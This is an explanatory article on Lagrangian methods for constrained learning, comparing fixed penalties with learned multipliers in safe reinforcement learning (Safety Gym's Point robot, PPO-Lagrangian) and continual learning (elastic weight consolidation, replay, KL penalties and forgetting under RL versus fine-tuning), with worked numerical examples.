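# Constrained learning in safe reinforcement learning and continual learning: Lagrangian methods for limiting harm and forgetting

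## Learning under a limit: the basic ideas

Constrained learning means training a model to do as well as it can on one measure while keeping another within a stated limit. Two branches of machine learning depend on it. Safe reinforcement learning tries to raise the reward of systems that learn by trial and error, such as robots, while keeping some measure of harm below a limit. Continual learning tries to teach a model one task after another while keeping the loss of older abilities below a limit. Although the two fields have different benchmarks and vocabulary, their central problem has the same mathematical form, and researchers in both approach it with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the limit that rises and falls during training.

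### A robot with an allowance of unsafe steps

A standard test case in safe reinforcement learning comes from Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A small robot named Point moves on a flat plane, using one actuator to turn and another to drive forwards or backwards. It has to reach a goal, which moves to a new random place each time the robot arrives. The robot should also stay out of hazards, which are circles scattered across the floor. The easier constrained version of the task has eight hazards in the current specification, Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*.

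The robot earns reward for moving closer to its goal and a bonus each time it arrives. Every time step inside a hazard adds 1 to a separate total, called the cost. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25, so the robot may spend up to 2.5% of its time in hazards on average. The hazards are circles that represent collisions, with no physical object to hit. Robots trained on reward alone took unsafe actions and earned higher returns by doing so, which means the limit reduces the reward a robot can earn.

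Some vocabulary makes this exact. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does. Strictly, it assigns a probability to every action the robot could take in each state. The *return* of a policy is the total reward it collects on average:

J_r(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *cost* J_c(π) is the same sum with the cost tally in place of the reward. (Ray and colleagues leave out the discount in their experiments and simply add up the 1,000 steps.)

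A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, combines these pieces. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function, a cost function, the discount factor and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The goal is to find the policy with the highest J_r(π) among those with J_c(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost limit. A CMDP can also have several costs, each with its own limit. The limit applies to the average cost, so a policy whose episodes alternate between costs of 50 and 0 meets a limit of 25.

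Eitan Altman set out the theory in his 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. By the time of Safety Gym, the CMDP had become the default way to formulate a safe reinforcement learning problem. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), linear programming can in principle solve a CMDP outright if there are few states and actions and the transition probabilities are known. The Point robot, however, has 48 continuous distance readings and no known transition probabilities. Its policy is a neural network, and the usual way to find the policy's reward and cost is to run it.

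### A network that must keep its old digits

The usual toy case in continual learning uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* notes that a modern network trained on all ten digits at once makes almost no mistakes. Split MNIST divides the same data into a *task sequence*, tasks that arrive one after another. In the order given in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, the network learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on through five pairs. During each task it sees only those two digits. In the harder version of the test, it must then sort any digit into one of ten classes.

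A network that trains on each pair in turn does badly at this because of *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned before, quickly and drastically, when they learn something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that the loss was far worse than anything seen in people, hence the word "catastrophic". Their result contradicted a 1986 guess by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues that the effect would be mild, because a new task makes many small changes to a network's weights and their effects on the old task might mostly cancel out.

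The network forgets the old task because training on the new one adjusts the weights to lower the loss (a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are) on the new task, and the objective doesn't include the old task. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) points out that the same network learns both tasks if it trains on a mixture of them. The network therefore has enough capacity for both, but training on them in sequence moves the weights away from values that would work for the two tasks together.

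Much larger models have the same problem. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on twelve specialised datasets, then built an add-on network to restore the general abilities this training had weakened. Even after the repair, the models held out for testing averaged 93.4% of the original models' general score. In *MedCL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical tasks, plain sequential training repeatedly caused performance on earlier tasks to collapse and then only partially recover. The timing of the collapses depended on the order of the tasks.

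One common remedy for forgetting is a *replay buffer*, a small store of examples from earlier tasks that the network trains on again while it learns the new one. In *MedCL-Bench*, replay kept performance fairly steady, while elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights that mattered to earlier tasks, only partly prevented forgetting. Relatively few stored examples can be enough, because learning a task usually takes more examples than retaining it.

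A network whose weights never change forgets nothing, but it also learns nothing. Researchers call the ability to retain old learning *stability*, the ability to learn new things *plasticity*, and the need to balance them the stability-plasticity dilemma. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the idea to Gail Carpenter and Stephen Grossberg's work of 1987, while van de Ven and colleagues trace it to a 1982 paper by Grossberg. An average score hides this trade-off, because a rigid network that scores 100% on the first task and 0% on the second has the same average as a plastic one that scores 0% and 100%. This is one reason to set a separate limit for each old task.

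### One template for both

Write θ for the adjustable numbers in a model, the weights of the network. Both problems then take the form

minimise f(θ) subject to g(θ) ≤ ε

and the two fields fill it in as follows.

| | Safe reinforcement learning | Continual learning |
|---|---|---|
| f(θ), to minimise | the return with its sign flipped, −J_r | average loss on the new task |
| g(θ), to hold down | expected cost, J_c | average loss on an old task |
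| ε, the limit | the cost limit d, such as 25 unsafe steps per episode | the forgetting tolerance, the worst average loss allowed on that task |
| Source of the figure for g | fresh episodes with the current policy | examples in the replay buffer |

A model is *feasible* if it satisfies every constraint. In *Primal Dual Continual Learning*, Elenter, Javidi and colleagues (2023) write continual learning as a constrained problem with one constraint per earlier task, so a network learning its fifth pair of digits has four constraints. They regard the tolerance as a design requirement in many cases, rather than a parameter to tune. In medicine, for instance, a regulation might set it.

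The last row of the table is important because measuring g for a robot requires letting it act, which can cause real accidents outside a simulator. Measuring g for a classifier only means running it on stored digits, which harms nobody. Nothing is lost if a network forgets the digit 0 halfway through training but relearns it by the end, whereas a robot that exceeds its limit halfway through may already have damaged something. However, the robot's measurements use fresh data, while the classifier's rely on the few old examples that fit in the buffer.

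In *Position*, a paper that argues for constraints in deep learning, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) reserve constraints for secondary concerns that are genuine requirements with a meaningful threshold. For a soft preference, such as keeping a network's weights small, they think a penalty term in the objective is more natural.

OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the difference between a fixed penalty and a limit with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine before training and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving may earn the most even after fines. With a limit, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine, called the Lagrange multiplier, until the car meets that rate.

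### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

The *Lagrangian* folds the constraint into the objective:

L(θ, λ) = f(θ) + λ(g(θ) − ε), with λ ≥ 0

The bracket is positive when the model is over the limit and negative when it is under. The multiplier λ sets how much weight the bracket gets. With several constraints, each has its own multiplier, and the terms are added together. In reinforcement learning, this amounts to training on an altered reward, r − λc, which is the reward minus λ times the cost at each step. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do this, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes it as a common way to find policies that respect their constraints.

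Now hold λ still and find the θ that makes L smallest. The value of L at that point is the *dual function*:

q(λ) = min over θ of L(θ, λ)

At any feasible θ the added term is zero or negative, so q(λ) is at most the lowest value of f that a feasible model reaches. Each λ therefore gives a lower bound on that value, and the natural next step is to find the highest such bound.

That search is easier than it sounds. For any fixed θ, L is a straight line in λ with slope g(θ) − ε. At each λ, the dual function equals the lowest of these lines, so it is always concave, and any local maximum is also a global one. Elenter and colleagues point out that this holds however irregular f and g may be, so it applies to neural networks too. The slope of the lowest line shows which way to move λ, and it equals the amount by which the current model exceeds its limit.

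*Dual ascent* climbs the hill by repeating three steps:

1. With the current λ, find the θ that minimises L(θ, λ).
2. Measure g(θ) − ε.
3. Replace λ with λ + η(g(θ) − ε), or with 0 if that comes out negative.

Here η is the dual step size. The first step can't be solved exactly for a neural network, so practitioners alternate a few gradient steps on θ with each update of λ. This is a *primal-dual method*, with θ as the primal variable and λ as the dual variable. The scheme goes back to the 1958 book *Studies in Linear and Non-Linear Programming* by the economists Kenneth Arrow, Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa.

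### A worked example

Suppose a model has a single adjustable number x, and we want to minimise (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1. Without the limit, the answer is x = 3, where the objective is 0. The limit rules that out, so the best feasible choice is x = 1, where the objective is 4.

The Lagrangian is (x − 3)² + λ(x − 1). Its derivative with respect to x is 2(x − 3) + λ, which is zero at x = 3 − λ/2. Substituting this x into the Lagrangian gives the dual function q(λ) = 2λ − λ²/4. The dual function reaches its maximum of 4 at λ = 4, so the best lower bound it gives equals the best feasible value.

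Dual ascent gets there without knowing any of this in advance. Start at λ = 0 with a step size of 1:

| Round | λ | x = 3 − λ/2 | Excess, x − 1 | Objective, (x − 3)² | q(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 3.06 | 3.94 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 3.52 | 3.98 |
| Limit | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

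Each round adds the excess to the multiplier, which halves the multiplier's distance to 4. Since x comes down to 1 from above, every round in the table breaks the limit, though by less each time, and only the end point satisfies it. These violations matter a good deal for a robot training in the real world, but hardly at all for a digit classifier.

The step size also affects whether the method converges. With η = 3, the multiplier goes 0, 6, 3, 4.5 and x goes 3, 0, 1.5, 0.75, with the swings shrinking until x settles. With η = 4, the method never converges, because the multiplier keeps jumping between 0 and 8 and x between 3 and −1.

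Suppose the limit is looser, x ≤ 5. The unconstrained answer x = 3 already satisfies it. The excess is −2, so the update would push λ below zero, but the rule holds it at 0 and the constraint drops out of the objective. This is an example of *complementary slackness*, which means that λ(g(θ) − ε) = 0 at the solution, so either the model is exactly at its limit or the multiplier is zero. Elenter and colleagues saw the same pattern in training when they set a loose tolerance for the first task in a sequence and its multiplier fell to 0.

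They also saw the opposite, where the multiplier could keep growing without end because the tolerance was too tight for the network to meet. The same happens in the small example if something else keeps x from going below 2. The excess then never drops below 1, so λ rises by at least 1 every round. A multiplier that keeps rising is therefore a useful warning that the limit may be impossible to meet.

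### The multiplier as a price

If we relax the limit in the example from 1 to 1.1, the best feasible x becomes 1.1 and the objective falls from 4 to (1.1 − 3)² = 3.61. That is an improvement of 0.39 for 0.1 of slack, or 3.9 per unit, which is close to the multiplier of 4. The match becomes exact as the change shrinks, because the best objective under a limit ε (for any ε up to 3) is (ε − 3)², and its slope at ε = 1 is −4. So the multiplier is the rate at which the best objective improves per unit of slack. A multiplier of zero means that a little more slack would not improve it.

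In continual learning, each multiplier corresponds to a limit on forgetting an old task. Under some assumptions about the loss and the flexibility of the network, Elenter and colleagues prove that this multiplier approximates how much the loss on the new task would fall if the tolerance on the old one were slightly looser. A high multiplier therefore means that retaining the old task makes the new one much harder to learn.

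For robots, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, read the price off a graph. They plot the best return they can get at each level of cost, and the slope of that curve is what one more unit of permitted cost buys. Their figures for the Point robot's goal task give a feel for the size. With a multiplier that follows the update rule above, the robot reached an average return of 22.83 under a limit of 25 and only 6.62 under a limit of 10. Fifteen units of permitted cost were worth about sixteen units of return. (The match to the limits was imperfect: measured costs were 25.52 and 9.06.)

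The return gained per unit of cost also changes along the curve. For a simulated hopping robot, Spoor and colleagues found that return climbs steeply until the cost reaches about 25, flattens until about 300, and then steepens again, so a weight that suits one limit can be quite wrong for another on the same task.

### Three ways to hold the limit

A *fixed penalty* adds c·g(θ) to the objective, with a weight c that the designer picks before training and keeps fixed. In the example, c = 4 gives x = 1, but c = 2 gives x = 2, which is over the limit, and c = 6 gives x = 0, which is safe but has a worse objective value than necessary. A *learned multiplier* can start at any weight, and dual ascent adjusts it to 4. The remaining approach, *projection*, leaves the objective unchanged and replaces any proposed step that would break a constraint with the nearest one that would not. In the example,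 it would change a proposed move to x = 3 into a move to x = 1.

With one variable and a bowl-shaped objective, all three methods can reach the right answer. Neural network losses are not bowl-shaped, so the highest floor may stop short of the best feasible value. This shortfall is called the duality gap, and researchers disagree about how often it spoils the result in practice. They also disagree about whether it is harder to retrain a model several times to find a good c or to steady a multiplier that swings. Projection is meant to keep the model within the limit at every step, but it takes extra computation and relies on approximations that can themselves fail. The other two methods may break the limit for much of training. All three control only g, which is a count of steps inside painted circles or a loss on a few stored digits, so it is still unclear how well a limit on g limits the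 harm or forgetting that people care about.

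## The case for a fixed penalty

A fixed penalty is the easiest of the three approaches to try. Ramirez and colleagues argue against fixed penalties for hard requirements, but they explain fairly why the method is so common. The penalised loss is a single number, so any standard optimiser and training schedule will work on it as long as the added term is differentiable. A training step takes about as much compute as it would without the penalty, because one backward pass gives the gradient of the whole sum. There is also no multiplier to update, so a badly chosen dual step size can't cause oscillations.

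In the worked example, the right penalty weight gave the correct solution. This also holds for other convex (bowl-shaped) problems but not for neural networks in general, and for some non-convex problems no weight works. Still, Ramirez and colleagues concede that moderate tuning is often enough to reach an acceptable balance.

### Preferences and requirements

A constraint suits a requirement, but some goals are only preferences. An engineer may want a model to stay close to an earlier version, other things being equal, without knowing how much drift would be unacceptable. Using a constraint would force the engineer to make up a threshold and treat nearly identical models on either side of it as a success and a failure. A fixed penalty only requires the engineer to decide how much performance gain would justify each unit of drift.

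Ramirez and colleagues think a penalty may also suit a proxy for the real goal when the proxy has no clear threshold. For example, a hospital may have a firm rule about which diseases a model must still recognise, but training can measure only the average loss on a few hundred stored scans. If nobody knows which loss corresponds to the rule, a limit on the loss is partly a guess, much like a penalty weight.

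### Elastic weight consolidation

The standard penalty in continual learning is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Picture a spring that holds each weight of the network near its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that mattered more to the old task. The procedure has three steps:

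1. Train the network on the old task, A, and save the final weights θ*.
2. Estimate the importance Fᵢ of each weight. Take the derivative of the log-probability of an answer with respect to that weight, square it, and average over examples from task A. A large Fᵢ means that a small change to the weight changes the network's answers a lot.
3. Train on the new task, B, with the loss below.

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (c/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

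Here L_B is the loss on task B and c is the penalty weight. (Kirkpatrick and colleagues write λ for c, but they chose it by hyperparameter search, so it is not a Lagrange multiplier.) After the second step the designer can discard the old data, since training on B needs only two stored numbers per network weight.

The formula comes from Bayesian reasoning. Training on A makes some settings of the weights more probable than others, and training on B should start from those probabilities. Their exact distribution is too complicated to compute, so EWC replaces it with a bell curve centred on θ*, narrow for important weights and wide for unimportant ones. The logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic, so the penalty is too, like the energy of a spring. The widths are set by the Fᵢ, the diagonal entries of the *Fisher information matrix*. Near a minimum this matrix matches the curvature of the loss,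 but it can be computed from first derivatives alone.

A network with two weights shows the effect. Suppose the old optimum is (0, 0), with an old-task loss of 0 there, and the new-task loss is ½[(θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₂ − 1)²], so that task B alone would pull both weights to 1. Let the importances be 9 and 0.25. With c = 1, setting the derivatives to zero gives

(θ₁ − 1) + 9θ₁ = 0, so θ₁ = 0.1

(θ₂ − 1) + 0.25θ₂ = 0, so θ₂ = 0.8

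The important weight barely moves and the unimportant one goes most of the way. EWC's estimate of the old-task loss is ½(9 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.8²) = 0.125. Other choices of c give other compromises:

| c | θ₁ | θ₂ | Estimated old-task loss | New-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.625 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.248 | 0.341 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.425 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.068 | 0.504 |

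Without the importances, two equally stiff springs tuned to the same old-task loss of 0.125 would leave the new-task loss at about 0.70 instead of 0.425. The problem includes no limit on the old-task loss, so there is no way to judge whether 0.125 is acceptable. If forgetting is only something to discourage, every row of the table is a legitimate answer. But if the old-task loss must be at most 0.1, c = 1 exceeds the limit, c = 2 sacrifices more new-task performance than necessary, and the designer has to keep retraining to find the value in between.

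Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same contrast in real networks. They trained networks on a series of MNIST tasks, each of which shuffled the pixels of every image in a different fixed order. With plain training, the networks forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the first task much better but left little capacity for learning the second, while networks trained with EWC learned both. They also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 (random play) to 1 (human level or better). Without EWC, the total score stayed below 1 out of 10. With EWC, the agents learned several games but scored lower than ten separate networks.

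The original EWC paper reports a test in which noise was added to a trained network only in directions that the Fisher estimate rated as irrelevant. Performance still suffered, so EWC evidently underestimates the importance of some weights.

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, identifies a related fault by starting from a constraint that the loss on every old example must stay exactly the same. Replacing this constraint with a squared penalty on any change, and approximating each change using the gradient at the old weights, gives the common version of the EWC penalty that uses the recorded labels. EWC is therefore a softened constraint with a tolerance of zero, and it is accurate only near the old weights.

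An example the network already classifies confidently has almost no gradient. All else equal, an example with 99% probability on the right answer counts about a hundredth as much in the penalty as one with 90%, although the network can still forget it in later training. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) reports the same vanishing gradients in classifiers and proposes a different repair. Wiest's repair keeps the basic form of the penalty but divides out the size of the gradient. It raised accuracy on the image benchmark ImageNet-R by a modest 2.00 percentage points over EWC (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07).

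### Staying close to a reference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback also relies on a penalty for change, but it measures change in a model's outputs instead of its weights. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to pick the best of four pieces of text and fitted a reward model r to their choices. They then trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on the modified reward

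R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y is the text the model writes, π is the model in training, ρ is the reference model it started from and β is the penalty weight. If π makes a text ten times as likely as ρ did, the penalty is β × log 10, or about 2.3β. The average of the log-ratio over the model's own texts is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the two models, which is zero only when they assign the same probabilities.

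The penalty serves several purposes. It keeps π close to the reference model, which matters because the reward model learned from texts that resemble the reference model's, and its scores mean less as π drifts away. In the style tasks, people judged only the style, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. None of these purposes implies a natural threshold, and nobody has a prior view on how many units of divergence are too many, so drift is a good example of a preference.

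Tuning β also looks manageable. When Ouyang and colleagues (2022) varied the weight in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, human ratings were best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and at 2. Since 2 is a hundred times the top of the best range, a coarse search over powers of ten would land close to a good setting.

A fixed β does not fix the divergence, however. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let β move:

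e = (KL − target) / target, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e)

With a target of 8, a measured divergence of 8.4 raises β by 0.5%. A divergence of 10 reaches the cut-off and raises β by 2%. At that rate, β doubles in about 35 updates. If the divergence falls below the target, β shrinks.

This is very nearly dual ascent on a Lagrange multiplier. One difference is that β changes by a percentage instead of a fixed amount per unit of excess, so it can approach zero but never reach it. The other is that the cut-off prevents sudden jumps. Ziegler and colleagues wanted comparable runs rather than a safety guarantee, but a fixed weight didn't give them the divergence they wanted, so they adjusted it during training.

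### Can a penalty alone make a robot safe?

*Reward shaping* means adding terms to a reward to guide learning. In its classical form, the added terms speed up learning without changing which policy is best. For safety, designers usually do want to change the best policy, so they subtract points for entering unsafe states. In 2016, Zachary Lipton and colleagues proposed a version in which a second model predicts the chance of reaching an unsafe state soon, and training lowers the value of actions in proportion to that chance. The usual concern is the size of the penalty, because the robot will still enter unsafe states for the reward if the penalty is too small, and will learn more slowly if it is too large.

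Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, argue that a suitable penalty exists and that it depends on the environment, with no need for a separate cost function. Their *Minmax penalty* is

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C}

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and policies. The controllability C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely, from 0 for no effect to 1 in the paper's deterministic examples. Suppose each step gives a reward of −0.1, reaching the goal gives 1, and D is 20. The penalty is then (−0.1 − 1) × 20 = −22 if C = 1, and −44 if C = 0.5. Hitting a hazard must be worse than the worst thing that could happen on a long, safe detour. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that under any harsher penalty, the best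 policy minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

Read literally, the definition gives C = 0 whenever two different policies are equally safe everywhere, such as two routes around the same hazard, so the theorem's formula makes sense only if such pairs are excluded. The theorem's second claim, that any milder penalty gives an unsafe policy, can't hold in general because the safe route is sometimes also the quickest.

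The assumptions also matter:

- Unsafe states end the episode, so the result doesn't cover a robot that may cross a hazard and carry on.
- Future rewards have no discount, and every policy under consideration eventually reaches an end state.
- All unsafe states are equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues give the example of breaking a vase and hitting a baby, which their method can't yet tell apart.
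- "Safe" means as safe as possible. In a slippery environment the lowest achievable failure rate may still be too high, and no limit exists to reveal it.

In practice nobody knows D and C, so the robot estimates the penalty from the lowest and highest values it has predicted so far. The penalty therefore changes during training, but unlike a multiplier, it doesn't depend on a stated limit.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested a learned penalty on a harder version of the Point robot's goal task, in which touching a hazard ends the episode. They compared it with a learned multiplier and with constrained policy optimisation, a method that corrects each update, both with a cost limit of 0. Over ten runs, the two constrained methods earned high returns but kept hitting hazards, while the learned penalty sharply reduced the failure rate but earned somewhat lower returns. This is good evidence for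 using a penalty when any contact is a disaster, but it has little bearing on the original task, where the aim is to make good use of an allowance of unsafe steps.

### Reinforcement learning and forgetting

Perhaps the lightest restraint on forgetting is to use no penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of teaching a trained model a new task. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate supplied answers, while *on-policy* reinforcement learning has it generate its own answers and reinforces the successful ones. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model, Qwen 2.5, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning reward depended only on success or failure, with no KL penalty. For a fair comparison, they trained dozens of models with different settings and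 compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and retaining earlier abilities.

Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new tasks with almost no loss on old ones. Fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but caused much more forgetting, especially in mathematics. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this difference to the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small digit-classification experiment and 71% in the language models.

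Their explanation is that a model that learns from its own answers only makes answers it already gives more or less likely, so it tends to settle on the nearest successful policy. They prove this for success-or-failure rewards under simplifying assumptions. Training on supplied answers may instead pull the model towards any policy, however distant. As a check, they worked out the correct labelling closest to the original digit classifier and fine-tuned on that, and the network forgot even less than under reinforcement learning. So the policy a model ends up with seems to affect forgetting more than the algorithm used to train it. EWC penalises the change in weights scaled by Fisher importance, but that measure predicted forgetting with an R² of only 0.58 in the same digit experiment.

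Later work mostly confirms the gap in forgetting between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but disputes the reason. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general-knowledge questions. Fine-tuning gained 11.1 points on those questions but lost an average of 38.5 on other tasks, while reinforcement learning gained 14.6 and lost nothing. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most tests, and the model also forgot little when fine-tuned on answers it regenerated at each pass through the data. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, they credit on-policy data for the reduced forgetting, but they found that divergence doesn't always track forgetting.

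In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found less forgetting in a reinforcement-learning model despite its larger divergence. This evidence is limited because they studied one model and measured divergence on the old tasks, whereas the claim in *RL's Razor* concerns the new one. By contrast, *GFT* (2026) reports that fine-tuning produced the largest divergence and the most forgetting. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports an exception in which a fine-tuned model beat its reinforcement-learning rivals on a difficult science test outside its training data, probably helped by having a teacher from the same model family.

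There is also theoretical support for the gap. In the simple two-part model of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on new data alone drives the weight on old behaviour to zero, while KL-penalised reinforcement learning barely disturbs the old behaviour. But the reinforcement learning target explicitly includes the old behaviour, so this result is partly built into the set-up.

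The most serious challenge comes from *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026). Luo, Wang and colleagues suspected that earlier tests used material the models had already seen, so they trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five recent tasks in a row. Average accuracy fell from 62.8% just after each task to 40.3% at the end under fine-tuning, and from 59.3% to 48.5% under GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, but still far too much to rely on it alone.

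Luo and colleagues think the usual KL penalty is computed on the wrong data. It measures drift on the new task, but they prove that drift on the *old* tasks bounds the loss of old reward. For small changes in the weights, the old-task divergence is approximately ½(θ − θ*)ᵀF(θ − θ*), where F is the old task's Fisher matrix. Keeping only the diagonal of F gives the EWC penalty, so penalising changes in outputs on old data is locally about the same as penalising changes to important weights.

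Computing F for a large model takes a lot of computation, so they penalise movement in the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. This raised final accuracy to 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best reinforcement-learning baseline. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%. They set the strength of the penalty before training and stated no tolerance for any task, so the best result in their comparison came from a fixed penalty.

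## The case for a learned multiplier in safe reinforcement learning

A fixed penalty works well when the designer only wants to discourage harm. Supporters of a learned multiplier focus on cases where the designer wants to keep harm within a specific limit, such as an acceptable collision rate. In OpenAI's words, "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs".

Ray and colleagues give two reasons for this view. First, nobody can convert a safety requirement into the right penalty weight, or check a proposed weight, without running the training. A limit is much easier to check, since you only have to count the unsafe steps and compare the total with 25. Second, a fixed weight takes no account of safety during training, even if the final policy is safe. A learned multiplier responds to violations as they happen, although it doesn't prevent them.

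The first reason becomes stronger as the number of requirements grows. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained a video-game character to reach a goal while facing a marker at least 90% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights. All seven produced characters that met the requirement, and many of those characters also navigated well. They then added a second requirement, to stay off lava 99% of the time, and tried all 49 pairs of weights. Only two pairs produced a character that met both requirements and still navigated well. When they added a third requirement, to avoid running out of energy 99% of the time, none of the 343 combinations worked. A better search would probably have found some that did, but the number of combinations grows sevenfold with each requirement, while a designer using limits only has to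 specify one more number.

The designer still has to be able to interpret that number. If the cost is an arbitrary score, the designer may need a trial run to see what values are normal. Roy and colleagues avoid this by using costs that are 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, so each limit is a share of the time. The Point robot's limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 is already such a share.

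### One round of training

The standard version of the method is PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray and colleagues tested in Safety Gym. It adds a multiplier to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. With the settings that Spoor and colleagues use for the Point robot, one round of training, or epoch, goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy for 20,000 steps, which makes 20 episodes.
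2. Add up the reward and the cost in each episode and average them.
3. Estimate two *advantages* for every action taken. The reward advantage A_r is how much more reward the action leads to than the policy's average from the same state, and the cost advantage A_c is the same for cost. Networks called critics estimate these averages. The combined advantage is (A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ).
4. Make actions with a positive combined advantage more likely and the others less likely. PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% in one round.
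5. Update λ by dual ascent, to max(0, λ + η(cost − limit)).

Suppose a short cut through a hazard has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 4. At λ = 0.2 its combined advantage is (2 − 0.8)/1.2 = 1, so the robot takes the short cut more often. At λ = 1 the combined advantage is (2 − 4)/2 = −1, so the robot takes it less often. The sign changes at λ = 0.5. Dividing by 1 + λ doesn't change how the actions rank, but it stops a large multiplier from causing huge changes to the policy.

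### Why the multiplier should move slowly

The fifth step uses the current policy's cost to determine whether λ is too high or too low. This works only if the policy has had time to respond to the current λ. Otherwise, λ may already be high enough but keep rising, because the measured cost still reflects the lower values of λ under which the policy was trained.

*An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes* (Borkar, 2005) dealt with this by running the updates at different speeds. In an *actor-critic* method, the actor is the policy and the critic estimates how well the policy does. In Borkar's analysis, both learn quickly while the multiplier λ changes slowly, so λ is almost constant relative to the policy's updates. The original algorithm stored its estimates in a look-up table rather than a neural network.

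Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, carried the idea over to neural networks. They state the conditions on the step sizes, with η_λ(k) for the multiplier and η_θ(k) for the policy at update k:

Σ η_λ(k) = Σ η_θ(k) = ∞, Σ (η_λ(k)² + η_θ(k)²) < ∞, and η_λ(k)/η_θ(k) → 0

The first condition keeps the step sizes from shrinking so quickly that the policy or the multiplier stops short of convergence. The second makes the effect of random measurement errors die away. The third makes the multiplier update more slowly than the policy. For example, η_λ = 1/k and η_θ = 1/k^0.6 meet all three conditions, and after 100,000 updates the multiplier's step size is a hundredth of the policy's. The critic has to update at a third speed, faster than the policy's.

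Practitioners mostly don't follow these conditions exactly. Spoor and colleagues, for instance, keep η fixed at 0.035 and get some separation by running 20 policy-update iterations in each epoch. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that with a slow multiplier, the policy may break its limit many times before the penalty takes full effect.

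### Reward constrained policy optimization

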